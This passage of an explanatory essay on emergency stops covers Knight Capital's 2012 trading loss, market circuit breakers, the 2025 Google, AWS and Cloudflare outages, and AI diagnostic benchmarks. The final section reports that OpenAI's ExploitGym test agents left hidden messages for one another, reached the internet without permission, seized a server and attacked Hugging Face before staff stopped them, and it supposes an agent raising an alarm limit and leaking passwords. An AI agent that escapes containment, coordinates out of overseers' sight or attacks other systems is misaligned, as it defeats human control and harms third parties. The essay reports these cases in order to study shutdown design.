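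When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders once a customer's purchase or sale was complete. SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning them.

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is only an average, and Knight made part of the loss later, when it got rid of the shares. A stop would have kept Knight from building up more shares, but it would not have undone the earlier trades, just as cutting off the trim on a 737 MAX left the stabiliser where it was.

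Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to any system that could block orders. The unwanted trades would have exceeded the limit in less than a second at the day's average pace. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions had come from.

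Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who tried to diagnose SMARS while it was still trading. They reasonably suspected the latest change and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But incoming orders still carried the setting that activated the old Power Peg function, so without the new code, these seven servers began to run it as well.

Removing an update works only if the update is the cause, whereas disconnecting SMARS from the market would have worked whatever the cause. According to the SEC, Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but the firm had no procedures to guide them in such an incident. The SEC's order does not describe anyone asking to stop SMARS and being refused, so poor preparation explains the delay better than a lack of courage does.

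Disconnecting SMARS would have been expensive, since it carried at least 1% of American share trading. But by the cost rule from the resin plant, even a false stop costing $10 million would have been worth risking to save a minute of such losses. An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. If Knight's software had been set to cut off SMARS when its unwanted positions reached $100 million, it would have acted after about 40 seconds. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

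Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data. Managers fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

### Who can stop trading, and on what sign

Several kinds of stop now exist, and they differ in how much of the market they affect.

| Stop | Who or what acts | Sign | Effect |
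|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | The broker's own controls | An order exceeds a financial limit or looks like an error or a duplicate | The order never reaches the market |
| US price bands | The exchanges' systems | Quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Trading in one security pauses for 5 minutes |
| US market-wide circuit breaker | The exchanges together | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Share trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the day at 20% |
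| Exchange or broker kill switch | The exchange, the broker or the trading firm | The firm reaches a preset limit, or someone sees a malfunction | One firm's open orders disappear and it cannot send new ones |
| EU kill function | The trading firm | The firm judges that there is an emergency | The firm cancels any or all of its unfilled orders at once |

The market access rule dates from November 2010, so it already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to block orders that would take them past preset limits. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS but did not adequately check the orders SMARS sent out. The SEC announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight lost about that much in 70 seconds, so the trading loss gave other firms a much stronger reason than the penalty to improve their controls.

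In 2013, regulators introduced price bands to replace the simpler pauses adopted after the flash crash. Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain how the bands work in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, for example, no trade may take place below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95 and nobody will pay that much, a 15-second wait begins. Trading continues if buyers accept the offers or sellers withdraw them within that time. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. The bands are wider for smaller companies and cheap shares, and at the time of the study they doubled near the start and end of the trading day.

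Exchanges began offering kill switches after the Knight loss. A firm can typically set a limit on its exposure in advance, and the exchange cuts the firm off if it reaches that limit. This helps when the firm's own controls have failed. It also stops only the firm with the problem, whereas a price band restricts everyone who wants to trade the share.

Since January 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange they use. Compliance staff must have access to this function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader sent each order, which makes it easier to stop only the faulty part. Knight would have had to block new orders as well as cancel unfilled ones, because Power Peg kept sending orders that turned into trades almost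 at once.

Some Asian exchanges can stop automated trading while leaving people free to trade. South Korea's *sidecar* suspends program trading, in which computers trade whole groups of shares, for five minutes after sharp moves in futures. Thailand's exchange halted its market on 4 March 2026 after an 8% fall. The news site MGR Online (2026) reported that the exchange also asked members to keep program trading off from the reopening until the close.

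### How often price bands stop trading needlessly

Moise and Flaherty, two economists at the SEC, counted how often the bands triggered waits and pauses between May and August 2014. Among smaller stocks and funds, the 15-second wait began about twice per security per day, but only about one wait in 500 led to a pause. Most waits ended because the quotes moved away from the limit. The wait therefore prevented many unnecessary halts, though it delayed the necessary ones by 15 seconds.

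At least one smaller security still had a pause on every day of the study. Prices tended to move back inside the old bands afterwards, which suggests that many pauses came from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than from news. Those pauses may still have been useful, since stopping at such a moment may prevent trades at absurd prices. Other pauses were harder to defend because bad reference prices had put the bands in the wrong place. This caused many of the events in smaller securities, according to the exchanges' own assessment.

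Moise and Flaherty found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades compared with the simpler pauses that the bands had replaced. The comparison is rough because they had to use cancelled trades as a stand-in for erroneous ones.

On 24 August 2015 the bands caused far more pauses than expected. The SEC counted 1,278, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors buy and sell like shares, accounted for 1,058 of them. Those pauses affected only 327 products, an average of more than three each.

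A fund of this kind normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares the funds held, so traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth. The funds' prices fell, which set off pauses, and the pauses made it even harder to trade the funds against their shares. Stopping part of a closely connected market can therefore spread a disturbance.

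The delays do not fully explain the price swings, because a large fund that tracked Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all of those shares had opened on time. An SEC staff analysis found that trading in the largest companies in the minutes after the opening was over 400% higher than normal, at a time of day when buyers and sellers are usually scarce. BlackRock, in a paper republished by Hedge Fund Alpha, blames investors' heavy use of stop orders and of orders to trade at any price.

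InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports some commentators' view that the five-minute pauses were too short for prices to settle, so trading in some funds stopped again soon after reopening. This view is consistent with an older study, reviewed by Moise and Flaherty, which found that Nasdaq trading in 1997 and 1998 was more volatile after five-minute reopenings than after halts that lasted until the next morning.

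The S&P 500 fell only 5.3% at its worst that day, so the market-wide breaker did not trigger. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, NYSE suggested a further breaker that would halt the whole market once enough individual securities had halted. This would deal with the mismatch between the funds and the shares they held, but would also halt many shares that were trading normally.

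### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped American share trading four times in ten days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered each halt.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
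| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Systems promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices were less volatile after the reopening than before the halt.

That last finding is weaker than it looks. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, and the SEC's analysis of 2015 had found that the first 15 minutes are usually the most volatile part of the day, so the market would probably have calmed in that time without a halt. The group's members also ran the exchanges, and its advisers came from large investment and trading firms, so they were judging a system they had helped operate.

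Independent evidence is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts increased volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, reported that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, but Investment Executive noted that the same study found a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

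Halts are supposed to give people time to find a price, and with a pandemic closing much of the economy, the right price was probably lower. The further fall in prices after every halt therefore doesn't show that the halts failed.

In 2020, CME staff still had to halt futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. They did so about a minute after each circuit breaker tripped, and around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The delay did little damage, but during the flash crash fast traders had traded six times as many contracts in 14 seconds.

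### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

If investors expect a circuit breaker to halt trading after a 7% fall, some may hurry to sell at 6%, and their sales may trigger the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The first American market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997, gave some support to this idea. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. with the Dow down 4.54%. When it resumed half an hour later, prices fell fast, and trading stopped again at 3:30 for the rest of the day. Goldstein and Kavajecz, whose study Moise and Flaherty summarise, found that traders sped up their activity as a halt became more likely, and that offers to buy and sell remained available until the halt, then disappeared.

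SEC staff later decided that the triggers in place in 1997 had been much too low. The Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that the market had run short of buyers. In that sense the halt was a false stop. It may also have added to the selling, because investors knew the next trigger was close and would end the day's trading.

China had a similar experience in January 2016, when it introduced circuit breakers at 5% and 7% and suspended them within a week. An SEC advisory committee saw evidence of a magnet effect there and recommended raising the American trigger from 7% to 10%.

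The 2021 Working Group disagreed that there was a magnet effect. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and then reversed before reaching the trigger, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% trigger but didn't reach it. WFE also found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the halts. However, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. That could be a magnet effect, but prices also accelerate in crashes with no breaker nearby.

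The March 2020 halts cannot settle whether trading halts have a magnet effect, because only the halt of 18 March followed a long decline in which traders could watch the market approach the limit. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, which left no time for a rush to sell, and on two other days it came after only a few minutes of trading. The 1997 and Chinese cases suggest that a magnet effect is more likely when the triggers are low, close together and able to end the day's trading.

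### Korea's nine halts and a simulation of AI traders

South Korea has recently had much more practice with market-wide halts. The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026) reported the year's ninth halt on 15 October, after investors sold chip shares because they doubted that the artificial intelligence boom would last. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) had counted the 7 July halt as the sixth of the year and the twelfth ever, so nine of Korea's fifteen halts by mid-October had happened in 2026.

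South Korea's circuit breaker acts when the main share index, the KOSPI, has been down at least 8% for a minute. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), trading stops for 20 minutes and a 10-minute auction follows. A 15% fall has the same effect, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Requiring the fall to last a minute screens out momentary errors, and the delay matters little in a decline that takes hours.

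The halts did not stop the longer decline. The Korea Times reported another halt the day after one on 28 July. On 7 July, the index set off a sidecar at 10:23 a.m., which stopped program selling for five minutes, but it still reached the 8% limit that afternoon. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) reported that the index closed down 7.57% on 15 October, slightly above the level at which trading had stopped. The halt may have steadied prices, but a single closing price is weak evidence. Because several of these halts came hours after the opening, they should offer a better test of the magnet effect than March 2020 did.

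Automated traders may also change how well halts work. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated markets in which hundreds of agents, each run by a large language model, traded on news and prices. A false headline could crash the simulated market. Requiring agents to confirm news with a second source prevented the crash, but only if nearly all of them did so. When a random quarter of 800 agents missed the check, the headline still caused a crash in at least 80% of runs.

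Limits on each agent's losses worked better against sudden price falls, provided that agents stopped trading when they reached their limits. If the limits had made them sell instead, hundreds of agents would have sold during the same fall, as happened with stop orders in 2010.

The simulation also measured false stops, which are halts when there was nothing to protect against. A fast rule outside the language model halted the agents when prices moved unusually many standard deviations from normal. The table gives the average number of false stops per calm hour for 400 agents running on each of two models.

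| Agents | Halt at 3 standard deviations | Halt at 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Over a calm American trading day of six and a half hours, the stricter setting would halt the DeepSeek agents about four times and the Gemini agents about sixteen times. The Gemini agents bought whenever prices dipped, which moved the market more and triggered the rule. A threshold that suits one model may halt another too often, so a firm that changes its model would need to set the threshold again.

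## Cloud outages of 2025: restoring service before finding the cause

Knight Capital's staff tried to repair a trading system while it was still losing money, and their repair spread the fault. Engineers who run large internet services have a rule meant to prevent this, which is to restore service before looking for the cause. Four outages in 2025 tested that rule. Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out the computers and databases that other companies' services run on, and Cloudflare carries web traffic to its customers' sites and filters out attacks. When one of these providers goes down, many other services go down with it.

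### How one fault reaches every data centre

All three companies spread their work over many data centres so that a single failure cannot stop everything. Shared configuration, automatic retries and automatic failover undo some of that separation.

*Configuration* means the settings and data files that a program reads while it runs. Companies usually release new software to a few machines at a time, but they often send new settings to every machine at once, because a rule that blocks an attack is needed immediately. A faulty setting can spread just as fast. According to *Code Orange* (2025), a plan Cloudflare wrote after its two outages, a customer's new security rule reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

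A *retry* is a repeated request from a program that got no answer. Retries are harmless when one request fails, but when a service comes back after stopping for everyone, all the waiting programs may send retries at once and overload it, so that it stops again. The usual remedy is *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each program waits about one second before trying again, then about two, four and eight, with some random variation so that they do not all retry at once.

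*Failover* moves traffic away from machines that fail a regular health check. If the check fails healthy machines by mistake, failover removes them and the rest have to carry their load, much as Ohio's remaining power lines did in 2003.

### What engineers can do without knowing the cause

"Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority" in a major outage, according to Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, which tells engineers to ignore any instinct to find the root cause as quickly as possible. Hochstein (2026), in *Dear researchers*, explains that an engineer in an outage will undo a recent change merely because the trouble started soon after it, whereas someone debugging a program wants a permanent repair and needs good evidence for it.

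An article that O'Reilly, a technology publisher, produced with Google calls actions that help in many kinds of outage *generic mitigations*.

| Action | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Returns software or data to a version that worked | Nobody has checked that going back is safe |
| Divert traffic | Sends requests to another location | The other location has the same fault, or gets it half an hour later |
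| Switch off a feature | Lets the service do less work instead of crashing | Engineers have to invent the switch during the outage |
| Add capacity | Spreads the load over more machines | Other parts of the system cannot grow to match |
| Isolate | Blocks the user or the requests that trigger the fault | The harmful work cannot be separated from the rest |

The last column shows why the rule still requires some diagnosis. Engineers need to know roughly what kind of failure they have, as nuclear crews do when they follow symptom-based procedures, but they can look for the faulty line of code after they restore service.

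The social network Bluesky had an outage like this in April 2026. One of its services was requesting 15,000 to 20,000 items in a single message, and each item opened a new connection. The machines ran out of *ports*, the numbers that tell connections apart, then wrote so many error messages that they ran short of memory and crashed. Before they had found the true cause, the engineers gave each connection a random local address, which made far more combinations of address and port available. Jim Calabro, a Bluesky engineer, called this fix "crazy, but effective". The engineers removed it once they had repaired the true cause.

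Damage from an outage mostly accumulates by the minute, as Knight's losses did, and there is seldom one clear point of no return. The value of acting early therefore depends on how much time it saves.

### Google Cloud, 12 June: a prepared off switch and a surge

On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google released the feature one region at a time, but the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the release, so the rollout did not test the code that later failed.

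Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads, and copies reached every region within seconds. Service Control's new code could not handle the blank fields, so the service crashed worldwide, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

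Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had an off switch, which Google calls a *red button*, for the faulty function, but it was not ready to send out until about 25 minutes into the outage and did not reach every region until minute 40. Google did not explain the delay. A switch that worked as soon as the engineers wanted it would have saved half an hour, compared with ten minutes for an instant diagnosis.

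The smaller regions recovered first. Google had not given Service Control randomised backoff, so in some of the larger regions, many copies restarted together and overloaded the database they all read. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some reads to other databases. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in us-central-1.

Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, and that monitoring failed too.

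### AWS, 19–20 October: a 14-hour recovery

The AWS outage began in the *DNS*, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numeric addresses of machines. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on, and automation keeps its directory entries up to date. A program called the Planner writes plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply those plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how they interfered with each other:

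1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor tidied up by deleting very old plans, including the one now in use.

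DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia now led to no machines. The automation could no longer apply any plan to repair it, so engineers had to do that by hand.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | New connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the failure to DNS |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools needed for the recovery |
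| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the DNS entries, and the system that manages rented servers overloads |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and start restarting that system's machines |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers can start again, but their network settings are delayed |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects trouble with health checks |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off automatic failover |
| 2:09 p.m. | They turn it back on |
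| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ends |

Restoring DNS took 2 hours and 37 minutes, and the consequences lasted almost 12 hours more. AWS manages each physical server through a *lease*, which its management system has to keep renewing using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. The engineers had a kind of deadline, though no clock showed it, because the longer they took, the more leases the system had to set up again.

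Such a backlog can keep a system from completing any work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system can set up 100 leases a minute, in order, and each request expires after five minutes. If 400 requests are waiting, all of them succeed. If 5,000 are waiting, the first 500 succeed, and the other 4,500 expire and are resubmitted at the back of the queue. Unless the system discards the expired requests, it spends the next 45 minutes processing them, and by then the new ones have expired too. The system then works at full speed without ever finishing, which AWS calls *congestive collapse*. AWS engineers had no procedure for this and tried several remedies before they cleared the queues with restarts and limited incoming requests.

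The health checks later failed because AWS was putting new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. Servers alternately failed and passed the checks, although the underlying machines were often healthy. These changing results added load that slowed the checks, and automatic failover began to remove working capacity. Turning failover off restored that capacity and ended the connection errors.

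At Three Mile Island an operator did great damage by turning down automatic protection. The same kind of override was right here because a mistake would have done much less harm. Leaving a few broken machines in service makes some connections fail, whereas the failover was removing machines that customers needed.

AWS also disabled the DNS automation worldwide. Its report lists this among the follow-up measures without giving a time, so disabling the automation may have prevented a repeat without helping to end the outage.

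Another failure that night fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. AWS's customer support site moved to another region, as planned. AWS had designed the site to bypass the account lookup system if it failed to respond. Instead, the lookup system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### Cloudflare, 18 November: a fault that looked like an attack

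Cloudflare's engineers took much longer to find the cause of the company's November outage. Cloudflare (2025) published its account the same day. The company scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot, using a file of characteristics, called features, that it refreshes every few minutes. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. At 11:05 UTC, a change to database permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicates. These pushed the file past 200 features, and the program that handles customers' traffic crashed when it read the file.

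Cloudflare was changing the database machines a few at a time, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs entirely on another company's equipment. That was a coincidence, but after a recent series of very large attacks, some staff suspected another one.

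The first automated test detected trouble at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline. (Elsewhere, Cloudflare puts the start at 11:20.) For the next hour and a half, engineers focused on an internal data store that was responding badly. At 13:05 they switched that store and Cloudflare's login service for companies to an older version of the traffic program. They did not yet know the cause. The older version had the same fault, but it gave every visitor a score of zero instead of failing, so errors fell.

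By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause. They stopped new files at 14:24, tested an old one and had it in place worldwide at 14:30. From 14:40 to 15:30 a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer control panel. The last services recovered at 17:06.

An early freeze on all automatic configuration might have shortened the outage considerably. A freeze during one of the recoveries would have kept a good file in place, while during a failure the engineers would also have needed to restore older files. But they mistakenly thought they were under attack, so freezing the files that help recognise attackers looked dangerous.

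### Where the time went

| Time since the start | Google Cloud | AWS | Cloudflare, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers begin work | 2 min | at once | 4 min |
| They locate the cause | 10 min | 50 min | 2 h 9 min |
| First action that helps | 40 min | 1 h 27 min | 1 h 37 min |
| Original fault repaired or switched off | 40 min | 2 h 37 min | 3 h 2 min |
| Recovery complete | about 2 h 40 min | 14 h 32 min | 5 h 38 min |

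Only Cloudflare's engineers did something useful before locating the cause. Google's and AWS's engineers diagnosed the fault first, so these outages are weaker evidence for restoring service before finding the cause than one might expect. Locating the original fault took only about 6% of the total time in both cases, though AWS's engineers then had to diagnose several more problems.

Between 46% and 82% of each outage's duration came after engineers had dealt with the original fault. The disruption was milder during those hours because many services were working again. Still, when the resin plant's time budget is applied to these outages, the system's own response takes up the most time. Companies would save more time by preparing for the restart than by training people to diagnose faults faster.

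### An off switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually increasing how much of each web request their filter could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size and was not needed at the time, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch meant for faulty filter rules.

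Cloudflare had used the switch several times in earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But nobody had ever used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. According to Cloudflare's report on the December outage (Cloudflare, 2025), the software skipped the rule correctly, but a bug that had been there for years made it then look for the result the rule would have produced. There was none, so the software returned an error to the visitor.

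The change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network within a minute. It affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automatic alerts arrived at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, which ended the outage a minute later.

A kill switch that has worked before can therefore still fail on a new kind of rule. Testing it means trying it on every kind of rule it can disable and checking that whatever normally uses the rule's result can work without it. Cloudflare could have used the actual shutdown as a test, since turning off an unused tool was not urgent, but the switch worked only through the system that changes every server within seconds. Sending the same command to a few servers first would probably have exposed the bug with little disruption. In an emergency, Cloudflare would still want the fast route, since customers had to wait 15 minutes for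 Google's red button to roll out.

In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, the reliability engineer Hochstein says he is a "huge fan" of kill switches. He thinks engineers can handle surprises better when they have more ways to change a running system, but he also points out that every such feature adds complexity and new ways to fail.

Staff also need to be able to reach the switch. Cloudflare admitted in *Code Orange* that in both outages its security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed, and that some internal systems had failed along with the network. In November, customers who were not already logged in also could not use the control panel to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down.

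### How engineers diagnose under pressure

In March 2017 about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports on three of those incidents.

In one case, a routine meant to set up a single test server began installing an incompatible program on several hundred servers, in batches every ten minutes. The engineers did have limited time, and they asked themselves how many machines they could tolerate losing while they diagnosed the problem. The site survived partly because the updating software was broken on a few servers, so those servers kept the old program.

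In another incident, a main server became so slow that simple commands took minutes. The company logged every command its engineers typed, and the logging system had jammed. Each attempt to investigate therefore had to wait for that system and added to its load. SNAFUcatchers calls such a circular dependency a *strange loop* and found one in each of the three incidents.

The engineers first looked widely for clues, then quickly formed, tested and dropped several explanations. They preferred basic typed commands to elaborate monitoring screens. In every incident, they discovered that their system did not work as they had thought. They thought acting was much riskier when they did not know the cause, which may explain why on-call engineers need a rule telling them to act anyway.

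Engineers sometimes had to sacrifice one goal to protect another, for example by keeping a business closed until they were sure its systems were right. Like grid operators who cut off customers, they can expect criticism even when the decision succeeds, as SNAFUcatchers observed.

The companies chose the incidents themselves, and the engineers had limited the damage in each one, so the workshop cannot show which habits separate good responses from bad ones. Hochstein complained in 2026 that most good research on incident response still came from safety science rather than software engineering.

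### AI systems as diagnosticians

AI tools can already save an engineer time. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how a colleague told him at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. He would once have spent an hour on this, but he asked the company's AI model, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. The fault was in a testing system, and no customers were waiting.

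In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes AI models as superhuman at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with causation. Palcuie works on keeping Anthropic's Claude running and has to repair it without its help when it goes down.

Several benchmarks published in 2026 support this mixed view.

- *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) gave eleven models 754 recorded faults in two demonstration systems. The best scores for diagnosis were 78% on one system and 68% on the other. In about three cases in ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it.
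- Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested AI agents on 90 problems in a live system with realistic background noise. Success rates differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure.
- *SRE-Marathon* (2026) made agents look after a system continuously while faults overlapped. The best scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them in time as the load grew.
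- *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) asked models to infer causes from written incident reports. They often invented plausible ones. In one case, a model blamed a general fault in the "backend service, API, or database" when the real cause was a configuration change in the equipment that distributes traffic.

Reports alone contain little evidence, so *CloudIR-Bench* is harder for the models than a live investigation would be. Its scoring also gave the wrong answer high marks because that answer shared many words with the right one, so a company choosing a tool by such scores could overrate the tool.

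Hochstein finds today's AI diagnostic tools inconsistent, and cannot easily tell from their output how much to trust them. An engineer in the middle of an outage has to weigh an AI diagnosis alongside other signals. Even a wrong diagnosis could be useful if it leads to a generic action. For example, if a tool identifies the wrong line of code in this morning's update as the cause, rolling back the update may still be the right response.

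### The case against acting first

Restarting a machine can destroy the evidence of what went wrong, and a fault that nobody understands may return. At the STELLA workshop, one team restarted an overloaded testing service. It recovered, but the same alert went off again soon afterwards. The lasting fix was to move to a new message server.

Acting can also widen the outage. In 2016 a fault in YouTube's memory system interrupted its videos worldwide for 15 minutes. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recall that engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, which did not fix the fault and set off a cascading failure.

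Google replies to the first objection that engineers can save logs while they restore service, and can take one faulty machine out of use without restarting it and study it later. Walcer and colleagues answer the second by advising engineers to practise their remedies beforehand and to take big risks only in severe outages.

Whether to try a rollback before diagnosis depends heavily on how much harm a failed attempt does. In an invented example, diagnosis takes 60 minutes and a rollback takes 10. If a failed rollback wastes only those 10 minutes, trying it first saves time on average when it has more than about a 17% chance of working. If failure also adds 30 minutes of new trouble, the chance must be above about 44%. A team therefore needs better evidence to try an untested rollback than a well-tested one, which is worth trying on a hunch. If the team has enough people to keep investigating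 during the rollback, less time is lost when it fails.

### What the companies changed

Google froze all changes to Service Control as soon as the system recovered. It promised to spread global data gradually, release new features switched off, and add randomised backoff. It also promised to make Service Control *fail open*, so that requests would go through if one of its checks broke. Letting requests through is a sensible safe state for a quota check, though not for a password check.

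AWS said it would keep the DNS automation off until it had fixed the fault and added protection against incorrect DNS plans. It was also limiting how much capacity failover can remove, much as Boeing limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. Engineers would still have to deal with bad health checks, but most machines would keep running. AWS planned to test how its server-management system recovers and to limit new work according to the length of the queue.

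Cloudflare has reported the most about the fixes it has completed. By spring 2026, it was releasing most of its internal configuration changes in stages and rolling them back automatically if errors rose. A program that receives a file it cannot read now keeps using the last good one. If there is none, the program either fails open or stops, whichever Cloudflare has judged less harmful for that product. Cloudflare also built emergency access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

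Most of these changes loosen the coupling between parts of the system. If a bad file reaches a few servers first, engineers or an automatic rollback have time to act before it reaches the rest.

The repairs were risky too. Cloudflare had also set out to replace dangerous manual steps in the system that manages customers' internet addresses. On 20 February 2026 it had another outage, which it attributed to a change meant to automate one of those steps.

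## AI agents: proposals for emergency shutdown

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Two weeks before the attack began, OpenAI's on-call staff had investigated an alarm about an earlier run of the same tests and advised that there was no need to stop the run. American legislators have since proposed several kinds of emergency shutdown for AI systems. Most concern the powers of governments and companies and barely address the engineer who sees the first alarm.

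### Why a group of agents is hard to stop

An *AI agent* consists of an AI model and a harness, a program that connects the model to files, accounts and software tools (Homeland Security Newswire, *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*). The model requests an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model requests the next one. An agent can continue like this for hours without anyone approving each step.

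Suppose the resin company uses an agent to manage maintenance. The agent searches the records, orders a new pump from a supplier, and raises the limit on a temperature alarm that has been going off too often. A manager notices the new alarm limit and switches the agent off. The pump is still on its way and the limit is still too high, much as the tail of the 737 MAX stayed in a dangerous position after the crew cut off the trim. The manager can cancel the order and reset the alarm, but nobody could get the plant's passwords back if the agent had also sent them to someone outside the company.

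Operators have less time to prevent such damage when many agents are running. If 100 agents each take an action every ten seconds, they take 12,000 actions in the twenty minutes a person might need to notice something odd, read some of the logs and telephone a colleague. Most of those actions will probably be harmless, which makes the harmful ones harder to find. Agents that can communicate also share what they learn, so stopping the one that discovered a forbidden shortcut does not stop the others from using it.

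### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments with some of its usual safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could really do. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

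| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving messages for one another on a shared server, and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Set off a security alarm | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, and took it offline |
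| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Set off another alarm inside OpenAI | Staff began to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and stopped the ExploitGym tests |

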